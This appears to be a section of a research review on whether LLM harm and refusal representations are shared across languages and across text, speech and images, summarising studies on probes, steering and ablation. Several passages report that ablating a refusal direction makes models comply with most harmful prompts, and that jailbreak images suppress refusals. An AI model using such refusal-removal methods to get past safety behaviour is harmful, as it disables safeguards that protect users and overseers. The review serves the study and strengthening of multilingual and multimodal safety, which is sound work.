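A probe can work in two languages without the harm directions being parallel, and neither property guarantees that the model refuses in both languages. Suppose harmful content shifts English activations along (1, 0) and Hindi activations along (1, 1). A probe that reads only the first coordinate works in both languages, although the directions are 45 degrees apart. The directions could also be parallel while Hindi activations vary so much from prompt to prompt that harmful and harmless ones overlap, so the probe fails in Hindi. Even with parallel directions and a working probe, the model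 will not refuse in Hindi if its later layers don't respond to the signal in that language.

Ablating one language's refusal direction can also change behaviour in another language when the two directions aren't parallel. Suppose refusal in Hindi depends on a direction b, and a researcher ablates a different direction a, computed from English. Ablation leaves a share 1 − cos² of the component along b, where cos is the cosine similarity between a and b. The last column below assumes that a harmful prompt starts with a component of 20 along b and none at right angles to it.

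| Cosine between a and b | Angle | Share left after ablation | Component left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60° | 75% | 15.0 |
| 0.76 | 41° | 42% | 8.4 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% | 2.0 |

If the model refuses whenever the component is above 10, ablating direction a stops the refusal at any cosine above about 0.71, including both 0.76 and 0.95. Refusal can therefore vanish even when the directions differ, so researchers who want to claim that the directions are parallel have to measure the angle.

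### Refusal directions in 14 languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most cited evidence for a shared representation. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues whose harm probes failed on new datasets.) The team translated AdvBench, two other sets of harmful instructions and Alpaca into 13 languages with Google Translate, and called the result PolyRefuse. They computed refusal directions with the method of Arditi and colleagues and tested them on 572 harmful prompts per language. WildGuard, a safety classifier, judged the replies after they were translated back into English.

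Before any intervention, the models refused most harmful prompts in nearly every language. Gemma 2 9B answered 0.4% of them in English and 7.9% in Korean. The exception was Yoruba, in which the models answered 57% to 83%, depending on the model.

Ablating the English direction greatly increased harmful answers across the other languages in every model tested. Ablating directions from German, Chinese and Thai did the same in three models, with compliance close to or above 90% in all the languages where the models normally refuse. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai brought compliance close to zero in most languages.

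This is strong evidence for sharing in the third sense, at least among languages in which a model already refuses reliably. Wang and colleagues also found high cosine similarities between the directions for different languages at the layer and token where they extracted them, which supports the second sense. But the shared directions may represent refusal rather than harm. The directions come from template tokens, and the researchers dropped harmful prompts that the model did not seem inclined to refuse, so "harmful" and "refused" label the same examples. They describe their analysis as concerning a stage after the model identifies harm.

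They also conclude that the direction transfers only among safety-aligned languages, meaning those in which the model refuses reliably, but their Yoruba results are less clear-cut. In Gemma, ablating the English direction raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, which removed about 70% of the refusals. Adding it lowered compliance from 58% to 28%. Gemma's Yoruba refusals therefore seem to depend largely on the same direction as its English ones.

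Wang and colleagues argue that translated prompts get past a shared mechanism because harmful and harmless activations are poorly separated outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when each class forms a tight cluster far from the other and close to 0 when the classes overlap. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. Separation measured this way can't explain the difference between German and Yoruba, because Llama answered 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, even though Yoruba had the higher score.

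### Directions from languages with few refusals

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little training data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three more such languages and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B. Without intervention, the model answered 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia) and 92.0% in Tajik.

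High starting rates make ablation hard to judge. If a model already answers 92% of harmful prompts, a direction that does nothing leaves compliance at 92%, which looks like success next to the figures for other languages. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the largest increase that was possible:

corrected effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.977, so the corrected effect is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.81. A value of 1 means ablation removed every refusal, 0 means it did not change the refusal rate, and a negative value means the model refused more often. The table gives the corrected effect for all 16 combinations.

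| Source of the direction | Tested on English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to change refusal even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably change refusal in any language tested. This slightly overstates the result, since ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%.

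The corrected values are also unstable when few refusals remain. In Tajik, 8% of the 572 test prompts is about 46 refusals, so a few changed replies can shift the result substantially. Her 95% interval for compliance in Bashkir after ablation of the Belarusian direction is 86.9% to 92.1%. If the starting rate were exact, the corrected effect would lie between −0.08 and 0.35, a range that includes zero.

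The top row of the table shows that the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik depend heavily on the English direction. Adding that direction also lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The lower half of the table therefore does not show that these languages use a separate refusal mechanism. It shows that the search for a useful direction from Bashkir or Tajik prompts failed, possibly because of the procedure itself. The procedure picks the candidate direction whose ablation most reduces refusal, but where the model hardly refuses, ablation can reduce refusal only slightly, which leaves little basis for choosing among candidates.

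Translation errors could also add noise. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and is least confident about the Bashkir translations.

The similarity between languages also varies by layer. At layer 30, where the English direction came from, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of about −0.01. Similarity peaked at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and at layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. These results all come from one model, but they show that a comparison at a single layer can miss a signal that appears at different depths in different languages.

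### Harm that a probe can read and the model doesn't act on

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) argues that models represent harm in low-resource languages but often fail to turn that representation into a refusal. This could explain why refusals are rare in these languages even if they depend on a shared direction.

One study extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. On average, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. The models refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource group.

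The researchers then computed a single difference-in-means direction from all ten high-resource languages. Ablating it at the best layer reduced refusals of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. The same direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. AUROC was above 0.85 in most and well above chance in all, including some in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful prompts.

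Aziz and colleagues found a shift in the scores that AUROC does not detect. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower along the direction than those in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models normally refuse. Adding the direction restored refusals, but low-resource languages needed a larger amount of it.

To avoid also raising refusals of harmless prompts, they trained a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. The method adds the direction when the classifier labels a prompt harmful and ablates the direction otherwise. In the six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, closing about half of the gap to the high-resource languages. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies and tended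 to overcount refusals, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

The failures that remained had different causes in different models. The table divides the harmful prompts that each model still answered.

| Model | Classifier labelled the prompt harmless | Method added the direction, but the model still answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
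| Gemma 2 9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |

Gemma fits the argument well because it nearly always refuses once the direction is added, but Qwen does not fit it well. In Amharic, the classifier correctly flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, yet Qwen answered 52.1% of all harmful prompts after the direction was added. The method may have added too little of the direction, since it sets the amount using prompts in high-resource languages, and prompts in low-resource languages need more. Or Qwen's later layers may respond less to the direction in Amharic, which would mean that the languages don't share the representation in the fourth sense.

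### The same comparison with hard negatives

All the harmless prompts in PolyRefuse come from Alpaca, so they are easy to distinguish from harmful ones. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested whether an English probe still transfers to other languages when the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Such prompts are also much harder for probes to classify in English.

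Logistic regression probes were trained on English activations and applied to machine translations in nine languages. The probes separated AdvBench from Alpaca in the easy condition, and XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts from its 250 safe ones in the hard condition. The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B. The translation score, chrF, measures how closely each prompt's characters match the English original after translation back into English, with 100 for a perfect match.

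| Language | Resources | Translation score | Easy negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 100.0 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | high | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Spanish | high | 76.6 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | high | 62.4 | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Arabic | medium | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | medium | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
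| Telugu | low | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | low | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | low | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With easy negatives, the result agrees with that of Aziz and colleagues. Hard negatives lowered AUROC by an average of 0.017 in the high-resource languages, 0.042 in the medium-resource ones and 0.276 in the low-resource ones. In Amharic, the probe was only slightly better than chance. The pattern was nearly the same in a second model, Aya Expanse 8B, where AUROC fell by an average of 0.251 in the low-resource languages.

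Poor translation does not seem to fully explain the drops. Balani and Panda point out that Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese have almost the same translation score but very different drops, of 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. They also found that the partial correlation between resource level and the drop, after controlling for translation score, was still about 0.70 on both models.

This control would miss the most important errors, because an XSTest pair may differ in a single word, and mistranslating that word can reverse the label while barely changing the score. Translation can also break the homonyms and figures of speech in the safe prompts. "Kill the lights" may become a phrase with no alarming word in it, or a literal statement about killing. The same model translated the prompts and then translated them back, so the second step may also have undone some errors from the first. Speakers of each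 language would need to check the labels.

The second control is for token count. Tokenisers, which split text into tokens, cut other scripts into many small pieces when they are built mainly for English and Chinese. For each English word in the original prompts, Qwen used 1.07 tokens in Mandarin and 8.19 in Telugu. Languages that needed more tokens tended to show larger drops. When Balani and Panda controlled for both translation score and token count, the correlation with resource level fell from 0.70 to 0.28 on Qwen and from 0.71 to 0.42 on Aya, and neither reduced correlation was statistically significant.

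Token count also did not correlate significantly with the drop in AUROC after controlling for translation score and resource level. Hindi needed slightly more tokens per word than Amharic on Qwen (5.34 against 5.16), but its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. Nine languages are too few to separate these influences. The drop is well established for these prompts and models, but the data don't show whether it is caused by scarce training data, the splitting of words into many tokens, or something else.

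### Why neither study settles the matter

The two studies give conflicting accounts of what happens inside the model, and neither study's results rule out the other account. To see why, suppose a model refuses when a prompt's harm score is above 6. The table gives invented scores for three kinds of prompt.

| | Easy harmless | Hard harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Amharic, if harm is represented but all scores are lower | −4 | −1 | 5 |
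| Amharic, if harm is poorly represented | −4 | 5 | 5 |

With easy negatives, AUROC is 1 in every row, and in both Amharic rows the model answers the harmful prompt. Adding 5 to each Amharic score makes the model refuse that prompt in both rows. But in the last row it then also refuses the hard harmless prompt, because the representation doesn't distinguish it from the harmful one. An experiment has to combine steering with hard negatives to tell the two Amharic rows apart.

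Aziz and colleagues test steering, but only with harmless prompts that were easy to distinguish from harmful ones. Their low rate of false refusals therefore applies to prompts such as everyday writing tasks. They also tested the classifier on harmful prompts that native speakers had translated, written or edited, and it still worked well on Gemma, but the harmless prompts in those tests again came from PolyRefuse. As Balani and Panda argue, a threshold adjusted with a few examples can recover refusals even from a weak signal.

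Balani and Panda use hard negatives but do not intervene on the model, so they can't show whether it uses the information their probe detects, or whether steering would restore refusals. Their evidence supports the claim that an English probe stops working on low-resource languages, which is narrower than their conclusion that the representation itself degrades. They did not train probes on those languages, and such probes might have found harm represented along another direction.

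For every language other than English, they trained the probe on all 450 English prompts and tested it on translations of the same prompts. A linear probe can memorise 450 labels, and their regularisation limits this but doesn't rule it out. If a Spanish translation produces activations close to those of the English original, the probe will give it the memorised label.

The probe's worse performance in Amharic might then mean only that the model matches Amharic sentences to their English equivalents less well, whether or not they concern harm. Training the probe on some of the English prompts and testing it on translations of the others would rule this out. Another check would be to train a probe on shuffled English labels and measure how well it recovers the same shuffled labels from the translations.

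Finally, both studies use activations at the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts group mainly by whether the model will refuse. If a model is about to answer a harmful request in Amharic, its activation there may resemble one for an accepted harmless request, even if its activation at the last instruction token shows that it recognised the harm. A low score at the last template token is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to recognise harm. Refusal can't fully explain Aziz and colleagues' high scores, because the models answered many of those harmful prompts, but the scores could still come from differences between AdvBench and Alpaca.

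### Probes trained in each language

*Minionese* fills part of this gap by training a separate probe in each of 18 languages. It also uses more closely matched prompts. For each of 385 AdvBench instructions, a language model replaced the harmful phrases with benign ones, and human reviewers checked that the structure and length stayed the same. For example, a letter "inciting violence or harm" became one encouraging peace and support.

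On Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, these probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 in the three better-resourced groups of languages, including some languages in which the models answered most harmful prompts. For example, Qwen answered 96% of harmful prompts in Swahili, which is in one of these groups. In Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the lowest-resourced group, the probes' AUROC fell towards chance in the late layers. These results suggest that each explanation is right for some languages. But the matched prompts still differ in vocabulary, so a probe that recognises words such as "violence" would do well on them.

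*Minionese* also compares the directions that probes use in different languages. The smallest angle between the English directions and those of other high-resource languages was 40 to 65 degrees. For the lowest-resourced languages, it was 85 to 90 degrees. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who report nearly parallel directions, but they compare differences in means, while *Minionese* compares probe weights. Two probes trained on different English prompts might also point in quite different directions, because there are only 770 prompts and thousands of coordinates. The angle between two such English probes would show how much of the 40 to 65 degrees is due to language.

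*Minionese* also searches for five refusal directions that separate harmful from harmless activations. Only the first worked well across languages, and even it barely separated the two classes in the lowest-resourced group. The search favored directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in languages other than English, so the first direction's success partly reflects how it was chosen. Its failure in the lowest-resourced group is more informative because it happened despite that selection. The search used stored activations, so it doesn't show that the directions control refusals in any of these languages.

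Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report an even weaker connection to English. They used questions from a safety dataset in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with machine translations that native speakers corrected. At layer 16 of each model, they computed the difference r between the mean activations for unsafe and safe prompts in each language, and measured how much of the English difference it contained:

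retained share = (r(English)·r(other)) / (r(English)·r(English))

Across Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in several. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, with a cosine of 0.46 to the English direction. The share depends on length as well as angle. The Swahili difference vector was only about 59% as long as the English one, so the share could not have exceeded about 59% even if the two had pointed in the same direction.

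The native speakers also rewrote the prompts to suit local culture. The directions from the literal and rewritten versions had cosine similarities of 0.95 or more, so cultural phrasing does not explain why both are so far from the English direction. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that heavy splitting of words into tokens, especially in Amharic, may have distorted the activations. They describe their evidence as correlational and call for activation patching to test it.

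These low cosines are hard to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' finding that one direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in Swahili and Amharic. The studies used different prompts. In PolyRefuse, the harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets, and translation preserves many of the differences between those datasets in every language. A direction can separate the prompts by one of these differences, and so transfer well across languages, without representing harm. Running both analyses on the same prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of prompts.

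### Shared recognition and separate refusal

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for where languages diverge inside Sarvam 30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and Indian languages. In most of the model's layers, a router sends each token through six of 128 small networks, called experts, instead of one large MLP. They used 100 harmful prompts, each with a matched benign twin, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

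Harm directions computed separately in each language were nearly parallel at layer 11 of 19. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The English difference vector was longer, at 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages, which is consistent with the lower harm scores that Aziz and colleagues found outside English.

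The researchers computed a second direction from replies that refused or complied, at the point where the model gives its verdict. This direction was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction at every layer (absolute cosine at most 0.10), and the change associated with refusal was largest in the last layers. The model thus seems to detect harm in the middle layers and encode refusal later, along a separate direction. This agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found at the two token positions.

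Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 while the model processed the prompt, but this had no lasting effect on the output. When they added it again at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful Indian-language prompts it had previously answered (95% interval, 50% to 78%) and only 4% of the matched benign prompts. A random direction of the same size caused refusals on about 13% of the harmful prompts. The random control and matched benign prompts make this stronger evidence than a steering test that uses only benign prompts that are easy to tell apart from harmful ones.

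This result is still not clear evidence that one language's direction controls another's refusals. The paper doesn't report separate results for steering a language with its own direction and with one from another language. The model also reasons mostly in English even when the prompt is in an Indian language, and about 90% to 95% of the characters in its reasoning are from the English character set. Steering during generation therefore acts largely on English text. To help show where the effect arises, researchers could compare steering during the reasoning with steering at the final tokens of the prompt, both in Sarvam and in models that answer directly.

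The study also tests sharing in the fourth sense. For each language, it lists the ten experts in each layer whose use correlates most strongly with harm. It then measures the overlap between two languages as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. At layer 11, the overlap between English and the Indian languages averaged 0.43, equivalent to sharing six of the ten experts. By the last layer it fell to 0.03, about what random lists would give. The overlap also rose and then fell in a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3 30B.

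If different experts produce the refusal in each language, safety training in English could easily leave gaps in other languages, even if they share a harm direction. But the overlap between the languages' lists of late experts would also fall to chance if the use of those experts were only weakly related to harm, because each list would then be mostly noise. Comparing lists from two halves of the English prompts would test this. Kompella and Mahajan treat the separate experts as a candidate explanation. To confirm it, researchers could send Indian-language prompts through the experts used for English and count how many refusals return.

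### An experiment that could decide

Researchers need to test hard negatives and run interventions in the same languages, measuring at both token positions, to tell whether the safety representation is weak or the model acts on it only weakly.

1. Native speakers write pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in each language. The two prompts in a pair share a topic and any alarming words, and other speakers check the labels.
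2. At the last instruction token and the last template token, the researchers fit a probe and a difference-in-means direction in every language. They test each one on new prompts in its own language and in the others.
3. They compare the angle between two languages' directions with the angle between directions from two halves of one language's prompts.
4. They add and ablate each direction in every language, with random directions of matched size as a control, and count refusals of both harmful and hard harmless prompts.

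The two accounts predict different results in a low-resource language, and two further outcomes are possible.

| Probes on hard negatives | Effect of adding the English direction | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The English probe works at the last instruction token | Model refuses harmful prompts but not hard harmless ones | Harm is represented in a shared form, but too weakly to trigger refusal |
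| No probe works, even one trained in the language | Model refuses both kinds of prompt or neither | Harm is poorly represented |
| Only a probe trained in the language works | Little effect, or refusal of both kinds | Harm is represented along a different direction |
| The English probe works | Little effect at any reasonable dose | Later components don't respond to the shared direction in this language |

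Whether languages share a safety representation could depend on the model as well as the languages. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction, Gemma nearly always refused, while Qwen often answered anyway, so a result for Amharic in one model may not hold in another.

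## Is the safety representation shared between text, images and speech?

Harmful requests can arrive as speech or as a picture with a question, and models often handle these less safely than text. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, report that Qwen3-Omni 30B complied with 20.8% of the spoken requests in one benchmark and 83.8% of those given as images. A safety representation could be shared between modalities in the same four senses as between languages: a probe trained on one modality works on another, the directions are nearly parallel, each direction controls behaviour in the other modality, or the same later components use the representation. But any of these could hold just because the model first turns the sound or image into something like text.

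### How images and speech reach the language model

Vision-language models usually have three parts (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*). A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector converts them into the format of the language model's token vectors, and the language model processes the resulting "visual tokens" together with the words of the prompt. Speech models have a similar layout, with an audio encoder in place of the vision encoder.

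Developers typically start from a language model that already refuses harmful text and add little safety training for other inputs, so the layers that produce refusals have learned to do so mainly from text. The audio encoder and projector may turn a spoken "How do I kill a person?" into vectors that the language model soon converts into those of the written question. If so, a text probe would work on speech, the text and speech directions would be parallel, and ablation would transfer, even if the model had learned nothing about harm from sound. A speech recogniser that passed its transcript to a text-only chatbot would give the same results.

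Some speech models do behave much as if they were answering from an internal transcript. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared speech models with "cascades", in which the speech recogniser Whisper writes a transcript and the same underlying language model answers from it. On a news-classification task, agreement between the speech model Ultravox and its cascade was 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa also found words of the transcript emerging in the speech models' intermediate activations, and concluded from erasing text information that the models need it to answer. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, at 0.54 on judging sentiment, so the internal-transcript explanation probably fits some models better than others.

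A model could internally convert an image into something like a caption. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) used patching on two Gemma 3 models, with 2,000 pairs of inputs that had the same text but different images. Image information entered the text tokens in early layers, and most of the image's effect on the final token later came through those text tokens. This is consistent with an internal caption but doesn't establish one, because the vectors at the text tokens could carry visual information in a form that no written description would produce.

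### One refusal direction for speech and text

Foo and Lee (2026) provide the most detailed evidence about speech in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. They used a synthetic voice to convert 588 harmful requests from AdvBench and two similar benchmarks to speech. They paired each with a harmless request about the same area, such as one about how security teams contain malware. At each tested layer, they computed a difference-in-means direction at the last template token, then ablated it on four categories of harm left out of the fitting.

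They measured refusal at the first word of the reply with a score that compares refusal words with compliance words, the same kind Weng and colleagues used. On Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, whose language model has 28 layers, this score averaged 6.85 on harmful speech before any intervention.

| Where Foo and Lee ablated the direction | Change in the refusal score |
|---|---|
| Audio projector | −0.013 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
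| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

The refusal score therefore depends on directions in the middle and later layers of the language model, and hardly at all on the direction at the projector. Layer 8 is another case where a probe can read information that the model does not depend on at that layer. The direction there separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.997, but ablating it barely changed the score.

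To test whether the direction transfers between speech and text, Foo and Lee gave the language model the same prompts as written text and computed a second direction from those activations. At layer 16, ablating this text-fitted direction while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of ablating the audio-fitted direction. Ablating the audio-fitted direction while the model processed text had 73% of the effect of ablating the text-fitted one. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76.

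A simple model produces a similar asymmetry. Suppose the refusal score depends only on the activation's component along the text-fitted direction t, and the audio-fitted direction a has a cosine of 0.76 with t. If a harmful spoken prompt's activation is 10 along a and nothing else, its component along t is 7.6. Ablating either direction removes all of that component, so the ratio of a's effect to t's is 1. If a harmful written prompt's activation is 10 along t and nothing else, ablating t removes all 10, but ablating a removes only 10 × 0.76² = 5.8, a ratio of 0.58.

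The measured ratios of 0.99 and 0.73 roughly follow this pattern. Harmful speech may push activations partly along a direction the model already uses to refuse text, and partly along others that matter less for refusal. This would support sharing in the third sense, because each direction affects the other modality, but only partly in the second, because the directions are about 41 degrees apart.

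### What the audio controls rule out

Foo and Lee repeated the ablations with random directions, and the score changed by at most 0.02 at any site in the table. This makes general damage from the procedure an unlikely explanation, although ablating a random direction barely alters the activations, as in text models. A stricter control used directions computed between two groups of harmless prompts. Over eight such splits, the score changed by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most.

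The stricter control matters because the harmless requests came from templates, whereas the harmful ones were ordinary instructions. When Foo and Lee recomputed the layer-16 direction with naturally written harmless prompts from XSTest, ablation lowered the refusal score by only 1.79, compared with 7.10 before. The 1.79 drop is almost four times the average for harmless-only directions but slightly below their maximum. Much of the original effect may therefore come from the difference in form between the two sets of requests, and Foo and Lee call the direction "refusal-linked" rather than specific to harm. The transfer figures have the same weakness, because a difference in form would appear in both the written and spoken prompts.

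Shared wording could also explain the transfer, since every recording was a word-for-word reading of a written prompt. Foo and Lee therefore had a language model paraphrase the requests and kept 47 recordings that preserved the intent but shared few words with the originals. On these recordings, ablating a direction fitted to other prompts had 75% of the effect it had on the original recordings (95% interval, 65% to 84%), while ablating random directions again did almost nothing, so the direction doesn't depend on particular words.

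Paraphrasing can't rule out an internal transcript, though, because a model can transcribe a paraphrase as easily as the original. Foo and Lee warn that the model may be reusing its text representation in this way. They confirmed that the model was using the audio by replacing the encoder's output with zeros, which lowered the refusal score by 4.7. But the same change would also lower the score of a model that transcribes speech internally.

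The results also show more about how a reply starts than about what it contains. In four models, ablation lowered the refusal score by 5.6 to 7.7 points, but it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5, which receives a written transcript alongside the audio. Foo and Lee measured transfer between text and speech only in Qwen2.5-Omni, using the refusal score and synthetic voices. A test with complete replies and human recordings could give a weaker result.

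### Text refusal directions applied to images

D'Incà and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction computed only from text also affects how models respond to images. They asked models to caption safe and unsafe images and strengthened the existing component along the direction d, which has length one:

h′ = h + α(h·d)d

At most layers, this made the models refuse more unsafe images than safe ones. But it also made them refuse many safe images, including 96.4% of them at one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Safe and unsafe images both had a large positive component along the refusal direction.

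For example, suppose the presence of an image contributes 8 along d, and the content contributes +1 if it is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. The component is 9 for an unsafe image and 7 for a safe one. Setting α = 1 doubles these to 18 and 14, so a model that refuses above 10 refuses both. Subtracting the 8 first leaves +1 and −1, so a method that strengthens only positive components affects only the unsafe image.

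D'Incà and colleagues estimated the visual component by averaging activations for randomly coloured images with no meaningful content. They subtracted this average before measuring the component along d. Their full method steers only if the result is positive, and sets the layer and strength without using unsafe images. Each cell below gives the refusal rate for safe images first, then for unsafe ones.

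| Model | No steering | Steering, visual component kept | Steering, visual component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% / 18.2% | 4.0% / 26.4% | 1.3% / 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% / 0.2% | 99.2% / 97.1% | 7.3% / 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% / 11.2% | 63.9% / 72.8% | 10.3% / 70.4% |

When steered with the text direction, Molmo2 refused nearly every image, safe or unsafe. The middle column's figures for unsafe images would, on their own, have made the direction look highly effective. A rise in refusals after steering is therefore not evidence that the direction detects visual harm.

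The last column is better evidence. After the researchers removed the visual component, the text direction distinguished many unsafe images from safe ones, which is sharing in the first sense. Strengthening that direction also produced refusals, which is half of sharing in the third sense. The other half would require a direction computed from images to control refusals of text. The method is also imperfectly specific to unsafe inputs. With it, Qwen3.5 9B refused only 0.6% of the benchmark's safe images, but the model's accuracy on an exam with images fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, which D'Incà and colleagues attribute to excessive refusal.

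Guo and colleagues provide evidence that later layers can still produce refusals for images and audio. They computed the average difference in activations between multimodal inputs and written inputs with the same meaning, then removed its component along the text refusal direction. Subtracting the remaining vector generally reduced harmful answers. This vector is at right angles to the refusal direction, so subtracting it can't directly add refusal at that layer. But in later layers, activations moved towards refusal, and much more for harmful inputs than for benign ones. This suggests sharing in the fourth sense, in that the components that produce refusals for harmful text seem to respond to other modalities once the activations are more similar to those for text.

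*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) appears to show the opposite. It found that the layers of Llama 3.2 11B Vision that separate harmful from harmless text did not separate queries with harmful images from benign ones. However, it compared activations without removing their visual component. If that component is large, it can hide a smaller difference due to harm, as it did in the models D'Incà and colleagues studied.

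### A direction that means "there is an image"

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared a text refusal direction with an image direction at three layers in each of five models. The 15 cosine similarities averaged 0.35 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.65, all far above what random vectors would give.

This is weaker evidence of a shared safety representation than it may seem, because the two directions come from different contrasts. The text direction compares prompts the model refused with prompts it answered. The image direction is the average change when a benign image is added to the same prompt, so it represents the presence of an image rather than visual harm. Jailbreak images moved activations in a similar direction to benign ones, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.99, but usually moved them further.

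Yin and colleagues calculate a probability of about 0.00003 that all 15 cosines would be positive by chance. This calculation treats the three layers of each model as independent, which they are not. If only the five models are independent, the probability is 1 in 32.

The image direction nevertheless affects refusals. The researchers tested LLaVA 1.5 7B on prompts that it refused as text. When they added a jailbreak image, the model refused only 15.9% of them. Subtracting the image direction at the middle layer tested raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 15.9%. Subtracting the image direction increased refusals more than subtracting the random vector in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer.

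The size of the effect depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Yin and colleagues mainly counted replies with a refusal phrase at the start, and by that count subtraction raised the refusal rate by an average of 41 percentage points. When a language model judged the replies and also counted evasive ones as refusals, the rate was much higher before the intervention and rose by an average of only 8 points.

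Subtracting the text direction also restored some refusals, so adding an image seems to move activations partly from refusal towards compliance. D'Incà and colleagues, however, found images on the refusal side of their text direction. Both results may be correct, because the studies used mostly different models and one measured activations while the other measured how an image changed them. But the positive cosines in the audit don't show that harmful images and harmful text share a direction. Testing that would require a direction computed from harmful and harmless images.

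### Requests that are harmful only in combination

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied requests in which an image gives harmless text a harmful meaning. For example, a question about replacing the parts of "this item" becomes risky if the picture shows a firearm. In a pilot test, 98.3% of replies were safe when the text expressed the harm, but only 53.3% were safe when the image did.

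The researchers examined 200 failures of Qwen3-VL 8B. In 37%, the reply did not address the risky part of the image. In the other 63%, the reply addressed it but did not treat it as a safety concern, for instance by identifying a firearm and then giving advice about it. These failures partly resemble those in low-resource languages where a probe can detect harm but the model still answers. However, naming a firearm shows only that the model recognised the object, and does not show that it represented the request as harmful.

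Xiao and colleagues tested whether text could supply the missing signal. They took the mean activation for harmful text that the model refused and subtracted the mean for risky image-text requests that it answered. Adding the resulting direction raised the refusal score on risky combinations, but it generally raised the score on harmless images and questions too. The effect was much more selective at a few layers, such as layer 16 in Qwen3-VL 8B and layer 15 in Gemma 3 12B, just before the layers where steering most directly triggers refusal.

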